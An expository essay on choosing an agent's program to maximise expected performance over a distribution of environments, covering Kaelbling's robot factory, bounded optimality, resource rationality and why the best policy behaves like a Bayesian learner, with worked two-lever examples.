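# Maximising expected performance over a distribution of environments, and what that objective leaves open about learning

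## The robot factory and the objective it sets

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a vacuum-cleaning robot or a program that plays chess or answers customers' messages. Designers usually have to fix an agent's program before they know exactly where it will operate, and a program that does well in one place may do badly in another. They often handle this by assigning a probability to each place the agent might operate and looking for the program with the highest expected score. The approach borrows from decision theory, where maximising expected value is the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve their behaviour by trial and error. This objective leaves much undecided, including whether the agent should learn once it is at work.

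Leslie Kaelbling (2020) illustrated the problem with an imaginary robot factory in *Doing for robots what nature did for us*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The engineers have to program each robot before it ships to somebody's house, without knowing which house it will be. Her test task is to make tea in any kitchen. She picked it because nearly everyone in the world makes a drink by putting leaves in hot water, and a human visitor to a strange house could work out how to do it by looking around for the water and the leaves. Kaelbling said she did not know how to build a robot that could do this, even though such a robot would still fall well short of general intelligence.

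The engineers' problem is harder when the robots' destinations differ more. In an earlier lecture for the Oxford Computer Science Department (2019), Kaelbling gave the factory two customers. One wants a robot to weld a particular model of car in his plant, so the engineers know exactly what it will face and can write a very specific program. The other wants a robot that will come to her house and do whatever she asks. Kaelbling called the household order harder but "a problem of the same kind". For both customers, the engineers want the program that works best on average over the situations the robot might face, though those situations hardly vary for the welding robot.

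### The terms of the objective

An agent's environment, or world, is everything outside it that determines what it observes, what its actions do and how well it scores. In *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025) define a possible world as including its state, the robot's objective there, and the laws by which things change. So two identical kitchens are different worlds if one owner wants tea and the other wants the floor swept. Other people can be part of a world too, as long as the designer can model them as following fixed strategies, which may be random or unknown. The objective does not cover a full game-theoretic treatment, they note, in which other people choose their strategies taking the robot's into account.

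The agent's history is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. A policy is a mapping from histories to next actions, or to probabilities over next actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as such a mapping, following the "agent functions" that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian introduced in 1994. It defines an environment as a mapping from a history that ends in an action to probabilities for the next observation, so swapping actions and observations turns one definition into the other.

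The robot needs the whole history because its current camera image rarely tells it enough to act well. The knife is in a closed drawer, the weight of a pot does not show in a picture, and the next room is out of sight. A robot that opened the drawer an hour ago ought to act differently from one that never did, even if both now see the same kitchen.

Under this definition, a learning algorithm running inside an agent is itself a policy, because learning means that experience changes later behaviour, and a mapping from histories to actions already allows for that. The survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, instead describes a policy as a mapping from states of the environment to actions, and learning as the process by which the agent finds a good one, which makes the learner and the policy separate objects. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023),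 by contrast, uses the history-based definition and treats "agent" and "policy" as synonyms. A program is the code that produces a policy when it runs on a given machine, and different programs can produce the same policy. Kaelbling speaks of programs in her talk and of policies in the chapter with Lozano-Pérez, and writes π for both.

The score V(π, w) measures how well policy π performs in world w. It can be defined in many ways, and *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses rewards. A function of the history, the latest action and the resulting observation gives a reward at each step, and the score is the expected total reward over T steps. The total is an expectation because outcomes can be random even within a single world, as when a robot's grip slips one time in fifty.

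T is the agent's lifetime, the number of steps it acts in one environment. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez have days or weeks in mind for a household robot. The designer has to specify the lifetime because changing it can reverse the ranking of two policies. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an environment with three opening moves. Over five steps, one move earns a total reward of 6 and the other two earn nothing. Over a thousand steps, one of those two is the best choice.

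P(w) is the probability that the agent will find itself in world w. It can be read in two ways, and the arithmetic is the same for both. For a factory that ships thousands of robots, the natural reading is the share of robots that end up in homes like w. Lu and colleagues instead read P(w) as the designer's uncertainty. Their simplest example is a set of coins whose biases the designer doesn't know, which is the reason for building an agent that tosses the coins and learns the biases. If the designer has only one robot, bound for one particular house, only this second reading applies.

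With these terms in place, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez state the objective as follows:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\, V(\pi, w)$$

To compute the expected performance of a policy π, we multiply the score it would get in each world w that the robot could encounter by the probability of that world, then add up the results. The objective is to choose the policy with the largest total.

The same π appears in every term of the sum. The engineers choose it once, before delivery, and nobody tells the robot which world w it is in. If the engineers could choose a separate policy for each world, the problem would split into many easier ones.

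The sum is also an average, so a world with a probability of one in a thousand contributes only a thousandth of its score, and a policy can fail badly there with little effect on its total. When an audience member asked Kaelbling about using the worst case instead, she replied that she was "being lazy" in writing an expectation. She said she would not want the worst case, but a more risk-averse measure could well replace the average, because a robot should not be allowed to burn down one house and make up for it in the next.

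### In the factory and on the job

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez call the time before deployment "in the factory" and the time after it "on the job". Learning can happen in both, and Kaelbling complained in 2020 that researchers routinely confused the two.

Learning in the factory suits engineers who know a domain well enough to simulate it but not well enough to write the policy by hand. Kaelbling's example is a robot hand that has to rotate a cube. The engineers build a simulator and run a reinforcement learning algorithm in it until the algorithm produces a good policy. She compares this process to a compiler because it turns a simulator into a policy, much as a compiler turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run. Dropping the cube a million times in simulation harms no one, so she would measure factory learning by how much computation it uses and how good the resulting policy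 is.

Kaelbling would measure an agent that learns on the job by the reward it accumulates from its first step onward, because its collisions and foolish actions count even while it is still learning. She thought most reinforcement learning papers of the time were really about learning in the factory. They usually plotted performance against the number of interactions with the world, which she considered irrelevant when the world is a simulator. Almost nobody drew either of the curves she was asking for.

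Her argument about the factory depends on a good simulator. Without one, engineers also need physical trials before deployment, which cost more than computer time. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez account for this by counting learning time in physical "playground" environments among the costs of the factory. In *The foundation of efficient robot learning* (*Science*, 2020), Kaelbling had already named the expense of data from real and varied environments as a critical difficulty for robotics.

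The case for counting reward from the first step is older than the talk. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore reviewed the usual ways of judging a learning algorithm and found most of them inadequate. They called a proof that the algorithm eventually reaches optimal behaviour "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", since an agent that quickly levels off at 99% of the optimum may be preferable to one that reaches the optimum slowly. Speed is also a poor measure, because an algorithm designed only to reach the optimum quickly may incur large penalties on the way. They preferred regret, which counts mistakes whenever they occur by measuring the gap between what an agent earns and what it would have earned by behaving optimally from the start.

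The formula includes only performance on the job. V(π, w) starts at delivery, so every cup that the robot breaks while learning its way around a kitchen lowers the score. The objective as written has no term for the cups it broke in simulation or the machine-hours used to train it, even though the factory has to pay for that computation.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez expect a newly delivered robot to have general skills, such as moving around, handling objects robustly, holding a basic conversation and remembering what happened yesterday. It will not know who the people in the house are, how they arrange their rooms or where they keep the whisks. It may also need new skills, such as tightening a bolt with the only wrench in the shop, and will have to learn them from a few demonstrations.

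### Two levers and a hundred pulls

No one can write out the sum for a household robot. For a small enough case it takes a minute.

Suppose an agent has two levers, A and B, and a lifetime of 100 pulls. There are two possible worlds. In world 1, which has probability 0.7, lever A always gives a reward of 1 and lever B always gives 0. In world 2, which has probability 0.3, the rewards are swapped. The agent sees the reward from each pull, but no one tells it which world it is in. Its score is its total reward.

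The policy of always pulling A scores 100 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, so its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.

Another policy starts with A and switches permanently to B if A fails. In world 1, A never fails and the policy scores 100. In world 2, the first pull fails and the other 99 succeed, so it scores 99. Its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 99 = 99.7. An agent that knew its world from the start would score 100, so this policy's expected regret is 0.3, compared with 30 for always pulling A.

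The switching policy is a tiny learning algorithm. The engineers write its rule in the factory, and the rule never changes afterwards. The history does change, so the rule returns A after "pulled A, got 1" and B after "pulled A, got 0". The designer knows in advance that world 1 is more likely and builds this into the rule by choosing A for the first pull. The agent finds out which world it is in after it leaves the factory, from the results of its pulls.

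The example is unusually easy for the agent, because a single pull shows which lever is better. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested a noisier version, also with two levers and 100 pulls. In the easiest of their versions with linked levers, one lever pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so one failure doesn't prove that a lever is the bad one. For the factory stage, they trained a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next, on a long series of such problems. Then they froze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On the job, the network still adapted to each new pair of levers, because its internal state kept responding to which pulls had paid. When the researchers withheld the payoffs from its input, it did no better than chance.

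### Whether to learn, how, and how to find the program

The objective counts only expected performance, with no separate credit for learning, so a designer who has written it down has not yet decided whether the program should learn on the job. The switching policy beats the stubborn one by 29.7 points because of the particular numbers in the example. If world 1 were certain, always pulling A would score a perfect 100 without any learning.

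If the robot should learn, we still have to choose an algorithm. Even the two-lever problem allows several. A policy that starts with B and switches after a failure scores 99.3. One that starts with A but waits for two failures before switching scores 99.4. Both learn, and both score slightly below 99.7. Anyone can make this comparison by hand. For making tea in an unknown kitchen, there are far more candidates and nobody can compute their scores, though Kaelbling holds that some program must be optimal once the distribution is given, which ought to settle the dispute over what to build into the robot.

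Somebody then has to find the program. Kaelbling thinks that much of what researchers in the field argue about is how to do this. Proposals range from having engineers write the whole program to having a computer search for it in simulation. Kaelbling first tried writing one by hand. As a new graduate at the research institute SRI, she had to get a robot with poor sonar sensors down a hallway. The robot kept crashing, and she spent weeks revising the program before the robot reached the end. She said that she, rather than the robot, had learned to navigate a hallway by sonar, and she decided that next time the robot should do the learning.

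## Programs, policies and the machine that runs them

Kaelbling uses π for both programs and policies. This causes no trouble in the example with two levers, because any ordinary computer can remember one failed pull. The difference matters in chess, where a policy that always makes the best move within the time limit exists as a mapping from histories to moves, but no ordinary computer could run a program that produces it. An engineer who looks for the best policy may therefore choose one that the robot's computer cannot carry out. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian restricted the search to programs that a given machine can run and found the best ones for a simple class of machines.

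### What a given machine can run

Russell and Subramanian's agent function is nearly the same as a policy. It maps the sequence of observations so far to the next action, without taking the agent's past actions as input. For a deterministic agent, this loses no information, because anyone who knows the function and the observations can work out what the agent did. The action can be null, as when the agent is still computing, so two agents that find the same move, one after a minute and the other after an hour, have different agent functions.

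The architecture M is the machine. At each time step it takes a program l, the program's current internal state and the latest observation, and returns a new internal state and an action. A step has room for only a finite number of instructions, so the program may not have reached a decision by the end of it. Running l on M against every possible sequence of observations yields one agent function, Agent(l, M). The functions that M can produce in this way form the feasible set:

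$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{ f \mid \exists\, l \in \mathcal{L}_M,\ f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that M can run. Feasibility is stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, and feasible on M only if some program running on M returns it at the right time.

Russell and Subramanian score agents with the same probability-weighted sum as Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez. They write **E** for the set of environments with its distribution, and define two optima:

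$$f_{\text{opt}} = \text{argmax}_f\, V(f, \mathbf{E}) \qquad\qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \text{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A perfectly rational agent has the function $f_{\text{opt}}$, the best of all agent functions, while a bounded-optimal agent runs $l_{\text{opt}}$, the best of the programs that fit its machine. Both are judged by the same score and probabilities, so the bounded-optimal agent can never do better than the perfectly rational one, and it does worse whenever no best function is feasible on its machine.

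In the two-lever example, suppose the machine stores nothing between pulls and observes only the latest reward, 1 or 0. It cannot switch permanently from A to B, because a reward of 1 could have come from either lever. The best deterministic program for this machine starts with A, then pulls A after a 1 and B after a 0. In world 1 it scores 100. In world 2 it alternates between the levers and scores 50. Its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, compared with 99.7 for the switching policy, which needs one more bit of memory.

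A finite machine always has a best program. Russell (2017) explained in *Defining Intelligence* that finite speed and memory leave a finite set of programs, at least one of which must score at least as well as all the others. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits, which allows 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Most of them do not play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result in a tournament. For the same reason, Kaelbling can be sure that some program for the tea-making robot is optimal once somebody has chosen the robot's computer and the distribution.

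### The chess program that moves too late

Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality to replace three older standards. One of these, perfect rationality, is familiar from economics and requires an agent to act at every instant to maximise expected utility given what it has observed. Choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so they concluded that no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

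AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, applies this standard to every environment that a computer program can describe. It gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and its policy maximises expected total reward under that mixture. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that this ideal policy takes no account of the agent's own computation, even though an environment with a very short description may need a great deal of computation to predict.

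Russell and Subramanian thought most AI researchers were pursuing calculative rationality. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Such a program is easy to write, since it only has to search every line of play to the end of the game, but it will lose on time before it finishes searching.

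An obvious fix is to take into account the computation that thinking requires. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971, and Russell and Subramanian call it metalevel rationality. For each decision, the agent picks the best combination of computation and action. Such an agent playing chess would examine exactly the lines of play that lead to the best choice within the time allowed. But working out which lines those are is often harder than choosing the move. Rough versions still help in practice, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead.

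Such a rule will sometimes stop the search one move too early. That decision is hard to defend on its own, because a better use of the same seconds was available, but we can defend it as part of a program that wins more games overall than any other the machine could run. Russell and Subramanian apply the standard of optimality to programs because designers write programs and do not control each action or computation separately. Russell later went further and said that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that we can only ask how to configure the system so that it does best on average.

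### Sorting mail against the clock

To show that a bounded-optimal agent can be built, Russell and Subramanian modelled a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, without knowing when that will be. When a signal marks the arrival, the machine immediately acts on the best answer it has.

The program is a fixed sequence of decision procedures, which could be neural networks of different sizes. Each procedure has a run time and a quality. For a mail sorter, quality is the probability that the procedure picks the correct bin. The machine runs the procedures in order. When the signal comes, or when the sequence ends, the machine acts on the output of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

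If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. A single procedure is also best if each second of run time carries a fixed penalty, but it is then the one with the highest quality after subtracting its total time penalty. If the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run a quick procedure first so that the machine has a result to return if time runs out before a slower one finishes.

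Russell and Subramanian illustrate the calculation with three procedures. Procedure $r_1$ has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, $r_2$ has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and $r_3$ has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

Suppose the program runs all three in order. It has no answer for the first 2 seconds, so a deadline in that interval scores 0. From 2 to 7 seconds the machine has only the answer from $r_1$, and the deadline falls there with probability 0.5. From 7 to 10 seconds it can use the answer from $r_2$, with probability 0.3. Procedure $r_3$ would finish at 14 seconds, after the last possible deadline, and contributes nothing. The expected score is

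$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25$$

Now run $r_2$ alone. It finishes at 5 seconds, the deadline comes later than that half of the time, and the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 again. With three procedures there are 15 sequences that use none of them twice, and we can score them all in the same way:

| Expected score | Sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | $r_2$; $r_1r_2$; $r_2r_1$; $r_2r_3$; $r_1r_2r_3$; $r_2r_1r_3$; $r_2r_3r_1$ |
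| 0.21 | $r_3$; $r_1r_3$; $r_3r_1$; $r_3r_2$; $r_1r_3r_2$; $r_3r_1r_2$; $r_3r_2r_1$ |
| 0.16 | $r_1$ |

Seven of the 15 tie for best. Some of these ties are trivial, because adding $r_3$ after $r_2$ adds a procedure that never finishes. The tie between $r_2$ and $r_1r_2$ is more interesting because the two programs behave differently. If the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, $r_1r_2$ has a poor answer and $r_2$ has none, which gives $r_1r_2$ an advantage of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If it falls between 5 and 7 seconds, $r_2$ has its good answer and $r_1r_2$ still has only the poor one, which gives $r_2$ an advantage of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

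The exact cancellation occurs because all three procedures happen to yield 0.1 of quality per second. If $r_1$ had a quality of 0.3, $r_1r_2$ would score 0.30 and beat $r_2$, but $r_1r_2$ and $r_1r_2r_3$ would still tie.

Russell and Subramanian's theorems don't rule this out. They prove that some optimal sequence is in increasing order of quality, and that some optimal sequence ends with the highest-quality procedure. The sequence $r_1r_2r_3$ fits both descriptions, but $r_2r_1$ scores just as well and fits neither. Bounded optimality identifies a best score, which several programs may reach, and the same can happen with learning algorithms.

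The theorems are still useful for finding an optimum. With 40 procedures, there are about a trillion sequences in increasing order of quality. Russell and Subramanian give a dynamic programming algorithm that builds the best long sequences from the best shorter ones. The number of steps it takes grows in proportion to the total run time of the procedures multiplied by the square of the number of procedures. For 40 procedures with run times of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 time units, that is about 1.3 million steps.

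They ran a simulation of this size, with letters arriving at random and 40 networks whose accuracy rose with run time. At around six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when they made the arrival times more variable.

### Learning the procedures before delivery

These calculations assume that the engineers already have the procedures and know how good each one is. Russell and Subramanian also considered what happens if the engineers have to learn both from examples. For each possible run time, a learning algorithm looks for the most accurate procedure and estimates its quality. The engineers then feed the procedures and estimates into the sequence-building algorithm, treating the estimates as exact.

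The resulting program's expected score is at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ below that of the best program. Here $\epsilon$ bounds how much worse each learned procedure is than the best one with the same run time, and $\epsilon_q$ bounds the error in estimating its quality. The estimation error counts twice because the algorithm may overrate the sequence it chooses and underrate a better one. Each bound can fail, with probability $\delta$ for a procedure and $\delta_q$ for an estimate, so the guarantee holds with probability greater than $1 - m(\delta + \delta_q)$, where $m$ is the number of procedures in the optimal program. For example, if $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\epsilon_q = \delta = \delta_q = 0.01$ and $m = 3$, the learned program is within 0.04 of the optimum with probability above 0.94.

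The engineers can do without a ready-made set of procedures, but then they get a program that is probably close to the best instead of certainly the best. They still need to know the run times and the distribution of deadlines. In Kaelbling's terms, all of this learning happens in the factory, because the algorithm is outside the agent and the delivered program is a fixed sequence.

Russell and Subramanian named agents that themselves learn as one of the most interesting open questions. They suspected that if such an agent's program is too small, it may have no largely stable best configuration to settle into. The program would then have to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it became obsolete. They also noted that an agent's learning may change which situations it meets later, and that researchers knew little about learning in such cases.

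### Allowing a faster machine

Bounded optimality in the strict sense depends on every detail of the machine. A slightly faster processor can change which program is best, and this makes general results hard to prove. Computer scientists who study algorithms have the same difficulty and deal with it by ignoring constant factors, so that an algorithm that always takes twice as long as another counts as equally good. Russell and Subramanian carried the idea over to agents. In the version for average performance, a program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some number k such that, for every other program l′,

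$$V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l', M, \mathbf{E})$$

where kM is the same machine made k times faster, or given k times the memory. They mostly use a worst-case version, which compares the lowest scores over environments above some level of complexity, and say that the results are almost identical.

This looser standard admits programs that only need better hardware and excludes those that would fall short on any machine. Two of the three mail-sorting procedures illustrate the difference. Procedure $r_3$ alone scores 0.21 on the original machine, below the best score of 0.25, but it qualifies because on a machine 10% faster it finishes in about 6.4 seconds and scores roughly 0.255. Procedure $r_1$ alone never qualifies, because its score cannot exceed 0.2 on any machine.

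Given this slack, a single program can handle any pattern of deadlines. The engineers find the best program for a known deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and string the programs together. With the three procedures, this "universal" program does nothing for the 1-second slot, runs $r_1$ for both the 2-second and 4-second slots, and then runs $r_3$. Russell and Subramanian prove that, on a machine about four times faster, it matches a program designed for the actual deadlines. The factor of four comes from the doubling, because a task that needs t seconds fits into a slot shorter than 2t seconds, and that slot and all the earlier ones together take less than 4t seconds.

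On the original machine, the universal program scores only 0.16 when the deadline is uniform over 10 seconds. On the machine four times faster it scores 0.5525, well above 0.25, but $r_3$ alone would score 0.5775 there, so the universal program is not the best choice on either machine. For engineers who already have the robot's computer, asymptotic bounded optimality is a much weaker recommendation than the strict kind, because it does not guarantee any level of performance on that computer and its definition sets no upper limit on k. Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous.

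### A best program that nobody can compute

Cognitive scientists later applied bounded optimality to people. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) defines the resource-rational mind as the one that achieves the highest expected utility over a lifetime, among all the minds a human brain could implement. For a single decision, the best heuristic is the one with the highest expected utility after a deduction for the time and mental effort it uses. Researchers derive that heuristic, compare it with how people behave, and revise their assumptions about the brain's limits if the two differ.

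By this comparison, people are sometimes too cautious rather than too hasty. In one line of work that Lieder and Griffiths review, researchers calculated how much evidence people should gather before judging, for example, whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and found that people gathered more than that. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepted the method but doubted that it can establish how people ought to think.

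Lieder and Griffiths call bounded optimality "attainable by its very definition", and they are right, because the best program is chosen from those the machine can run. The main objection is that someone still has to find that program. An optimisation problem becomes harder when it must also account for the time and computation that thinking takes, so an agent that could not solve the original problem is unlikely to solve the new one.

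The usual reply is that the agent doesn't have to. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (2022) points out that the regress arises only if we take the model to describe a calculation inside the decision-maker. An observer can use the same model to compare behaviour with an ideal, whatever process produces that behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good rules for most of our decisions. They add that these processes have limits too, so we should not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

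In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that this reply only moves the difficulty to evolution. In their formulation, evolution would have to search a class of possible cognitive architectures for one that chooses well enough on average over a given set of situations and stays within a resource limit. They prove that this problem is intractable for resource-rational architectures. The proof translates a problem already known to be hard into a search for an architecture, so a fast method for finding architectures would also solve the hard problem quickly. In their view, random mutation and selection do not escape this result, because random search cannot exceed the limits of tractable computation.

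By contrast, their theorems also show that it is tractable to find an architecture that maximises expected utility without regard to how much computation it uses, because a short general program can list every option and choose the best. The chess program that moves too late is an example. It is easy to write but needs a lot of computation to run. Requiring the program to run quickly makes it harder to design.

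For human psychology, it may be enough to say that evolution produced the program, but the engineers in a robot factory have to find one themselves. Settling for a program that is good enough does not by itself make the search feasible. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019) reports that guaranteeing even minimal rationality through simple, well-adapted heuristics requires astronomical amounts of computation, and that several plausible extra assumptions do not help.

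These results concern methods that are guaranteed to work in every case, and particular cases can be much easier. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter is one example. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022) gives another by deriving the best heuristic for a laboratory planning task. It treats thinking as a sequence of steps, each of which has a cost and may change which plan looks best, and solves for the rule that chooses the steps. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world must be "friendly" in some way that makes its problems solvable, though they say this is not yet an explanation.

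Russell recommended starting with very restricted machines and environments for the same reason. Nobody has shown that a household robot's problem is one of the easy ones. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian joked that they were not ready to announce the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. They expected the best designs for richer problems to be "rather arcane", and thought learning would play a large part in discovering them.

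## Why the best policy behaves like a Bayesian learner

Suppose for now that the robot's computer can run any policy the engineers choose. Even in an unfamiliar kitchen, the best policy then acts as if it started with the designer's probabilities P(w), updated them by Bayes' rule after every observation, and used the updated probabilities to plan the rest of its lifetime. This policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected score when the environment is drawn at random from a known distribution and the robot isn't told which one it is in. The objective includes neither beliefs nor Bayes' rule, so we need to explain why the best policy behaves this way.

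### The environment as a hidden state

Suppose the two levers from earlier now give random rewards. In world 1, lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and lever B with probability 0.1, and in world 2 these probabilities are swapped. A factory ships 700 robots to world 1 and 300 to world 2, and all of them start by pulling A. On average, the pull fails for 70 robots in world 1 and 270 in world 2. These 340 robots have identical histories, so they must all follow the same instruction. If they all pull B next, they earn a total of about 250, compared with 90 if they all pull A. B is better because 270 of the 340, or 79%, are in world 2. This is also the probability that Bayes' rule gives for world 2 after a failure.

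The argument extends to any distribution over worlds. We can combine the decision problems for all the worlds into one problem whose state includes the world w, which is hidden from the agent. w is drawn from P at the start and stays fixed for the agent's lifetime, and the agent sees only observations that depend on w. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that cannot see everything relevant to its choices. A policy's expected total reward in this problem is the sum over w of P(w) times V(π, w), which is the factory's objective, so the same policy is best for both.

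To see where Bayes' rule comes in, let h be a history of t actions and observations, and $h_{k-1}$ the part of it before step k. In world w, policy π produces h with probability

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1}) \; \prod_{k=1}^{t} w(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)$$

The first product is the same in every world, because the policy has no access to w except through the history. It therefore cancels when we work out how probable each world is given h:

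$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{P(w) \prod_k w(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}{\sum_{w'} P(w') \prod_k w'(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}$$

So opening a drawer is no evidence about the kitchen, but what the robot finds in the drawer is.

We can now find the best action after h by working backwards from the end of the lifetime. Let Q(h, a) be the expected reward from this point on if the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible:

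$$Q(h, a) = \sum_w P(w \mid h) \sum_o w(o \mid h, a) \left[ r_w(h, a, o) + \max_{a'} Q(hao, a') \right]$$

Here hao is the history extended by one step, and Q is zero once the lifetime is over. The reward has a subscript because it can differ between worlds, so the formula also covers a robot that doesn't yet know what its owner wants.

This conclusion is only about behaviour: the switching policy from the first two-lever example acts exactly like an agent that revises its probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0 and 1 after a failure, but its program stores one bit and does no arithmetic with probabilities.

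### Adding beliefs to the state

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving between states, and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Standard planning methods assume the probabilities are known. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the subject of Michael Duff's doctoral thesis *Optimal Learning* (2002), covers the case where they are unknown.

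We start with a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities. Then we add the agent's current belief to the state, so one state might be that the agent is in the hallway and thinks it 80% likely that the kitchen door sticks. Averaging over the belief gives the chance of each outcome, and Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief after seeing that outcome. We can calculate both in advance, so the enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with known probabilities and far more states.

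An agent that solves the enlarged problem needs no separate rule for exploration. Trying the door takes time, but it may lead to a belief that allows better choices later. The expected reward already includes both effects.

Two numbers are enough to describe the belief about a lever that pays 1 or 0. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, call them α and β. If every payoff probability is equally likely at first, both start at 1. Each success adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and the chance that the next pull pays is α/(α + β). Twenty pulls, divided in any way between two such levers, can produce about 1.1 trillion histories but only 1,771 combinations of counts. No one knows of a comparably short summary for beliefs about kitchens, so a household robot could at best approximate the Bayes-optimal policy.

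### Two pulls and one unknown lever

Suppose lever K gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55. Lever U gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a first pull of U gives an average reward of 0.5. If the agent has only one pull left, K is the better choice.

Now give it two pulls. An agent that starts with K learns nothing about U and faces the one-pull choice again, so it pulls K twice and expects 1.10. An agent that starts with U succeeds half of the time. After a success, the counts for U are 2 and 1, so U pays next time with probability 2/3 and the agent stays with it. After a failure, U's chance drops to 1/3 and the agent moves to K. Its expected total is

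$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.55 \approx 1.108$$

Pulling U first lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.05. But half of the time it raises the expected value of the second pull from 0.55 to 0.667, an average gain of about 0.058.

We can get the same total without Bayes' rule. For a given θ, the policy that starts with U, stays after a success and otherwise moves to K has an expected score of θ + θ² + 0.55(1 − θ). Averaging this over all values of θ gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 0.275, or 1.108 again. An engineer who scored every policy this way and kept the best would find the Bayes-optimal one without calculating a posterior, the revised probability distribution that Bayes' rule gives.

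The policy's advantage over always pulling K is (θ − 0.55)(1 + θ). This is negative whenever θ is below 0.55, so in 55% of the possible worlds the agent would have done better to always pull K. The policy still does better on average because it pulls U more often when U is good.

Bayes-optimality also requires the right plan, since an agent can have exactly the right posterior and still choose badly. Thompson sampling, a popular method, picks each lever with the probability that it is the better one, given the evidence so far. Here it starts with U 45% of the time, and its expected total over the two pulls is about 1.074, which is less than an agent gets by always pulling K.

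### Training a network across tasks

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy by working backwards through every possible history is infeasible for most distributions. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) argued that engineers could instead approach this policy through meta-learning, in which an outer training loop shapes a learner across many tasks.

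The learner is a network with memory. In each round, the engineers draw an environment from P(w) without revealing it to the network, reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state, and let it run for a lifetime. They then adjust its weights to improve the score. Over many rounds, the average score approximates the factory's objective, so training searches for the policy that maximises it. Once the network is deployed, its weights stay fixed, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

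Ortega and colleagues begin with prediction, where the argument is simplest. Suppose a network has to predict coin tosses, and each training sequence comes from a new coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Coins that tend to produce heads, tails, heads are over-represented among the sequences that begin that way, so the next toss is heads in 3/5 of those sequences. Bayes' rule gives the same 3/5. The network only has to match the frequencies in its training data, because the sampling procedure has already "Bayes-filtered" the data, as Ortega and colleagues put it.

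Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, give a short proof. They measure a predictor by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let ξ be the Bayesian mixture, which gives each sequence x its average probability over all the environments, and let ρ be any other predictor. The expected extra loss from using ρ is

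$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \xi}\left[\log \frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right] \ge 0$$

with equality only if ρ and ξ are the same. The expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Perfect training therefore ends at the Bayesian mixture and nowhere else.

Real training is imperfect and may not produce the Bayesian predictor. Genewein and colleagues list two conditions for it to do so: some setting of the network's weights must represent that predictor, and training must find that setting. The first condition requires memory, because without it a network's prediction cannot depend on earlier tosses, however large the network is.

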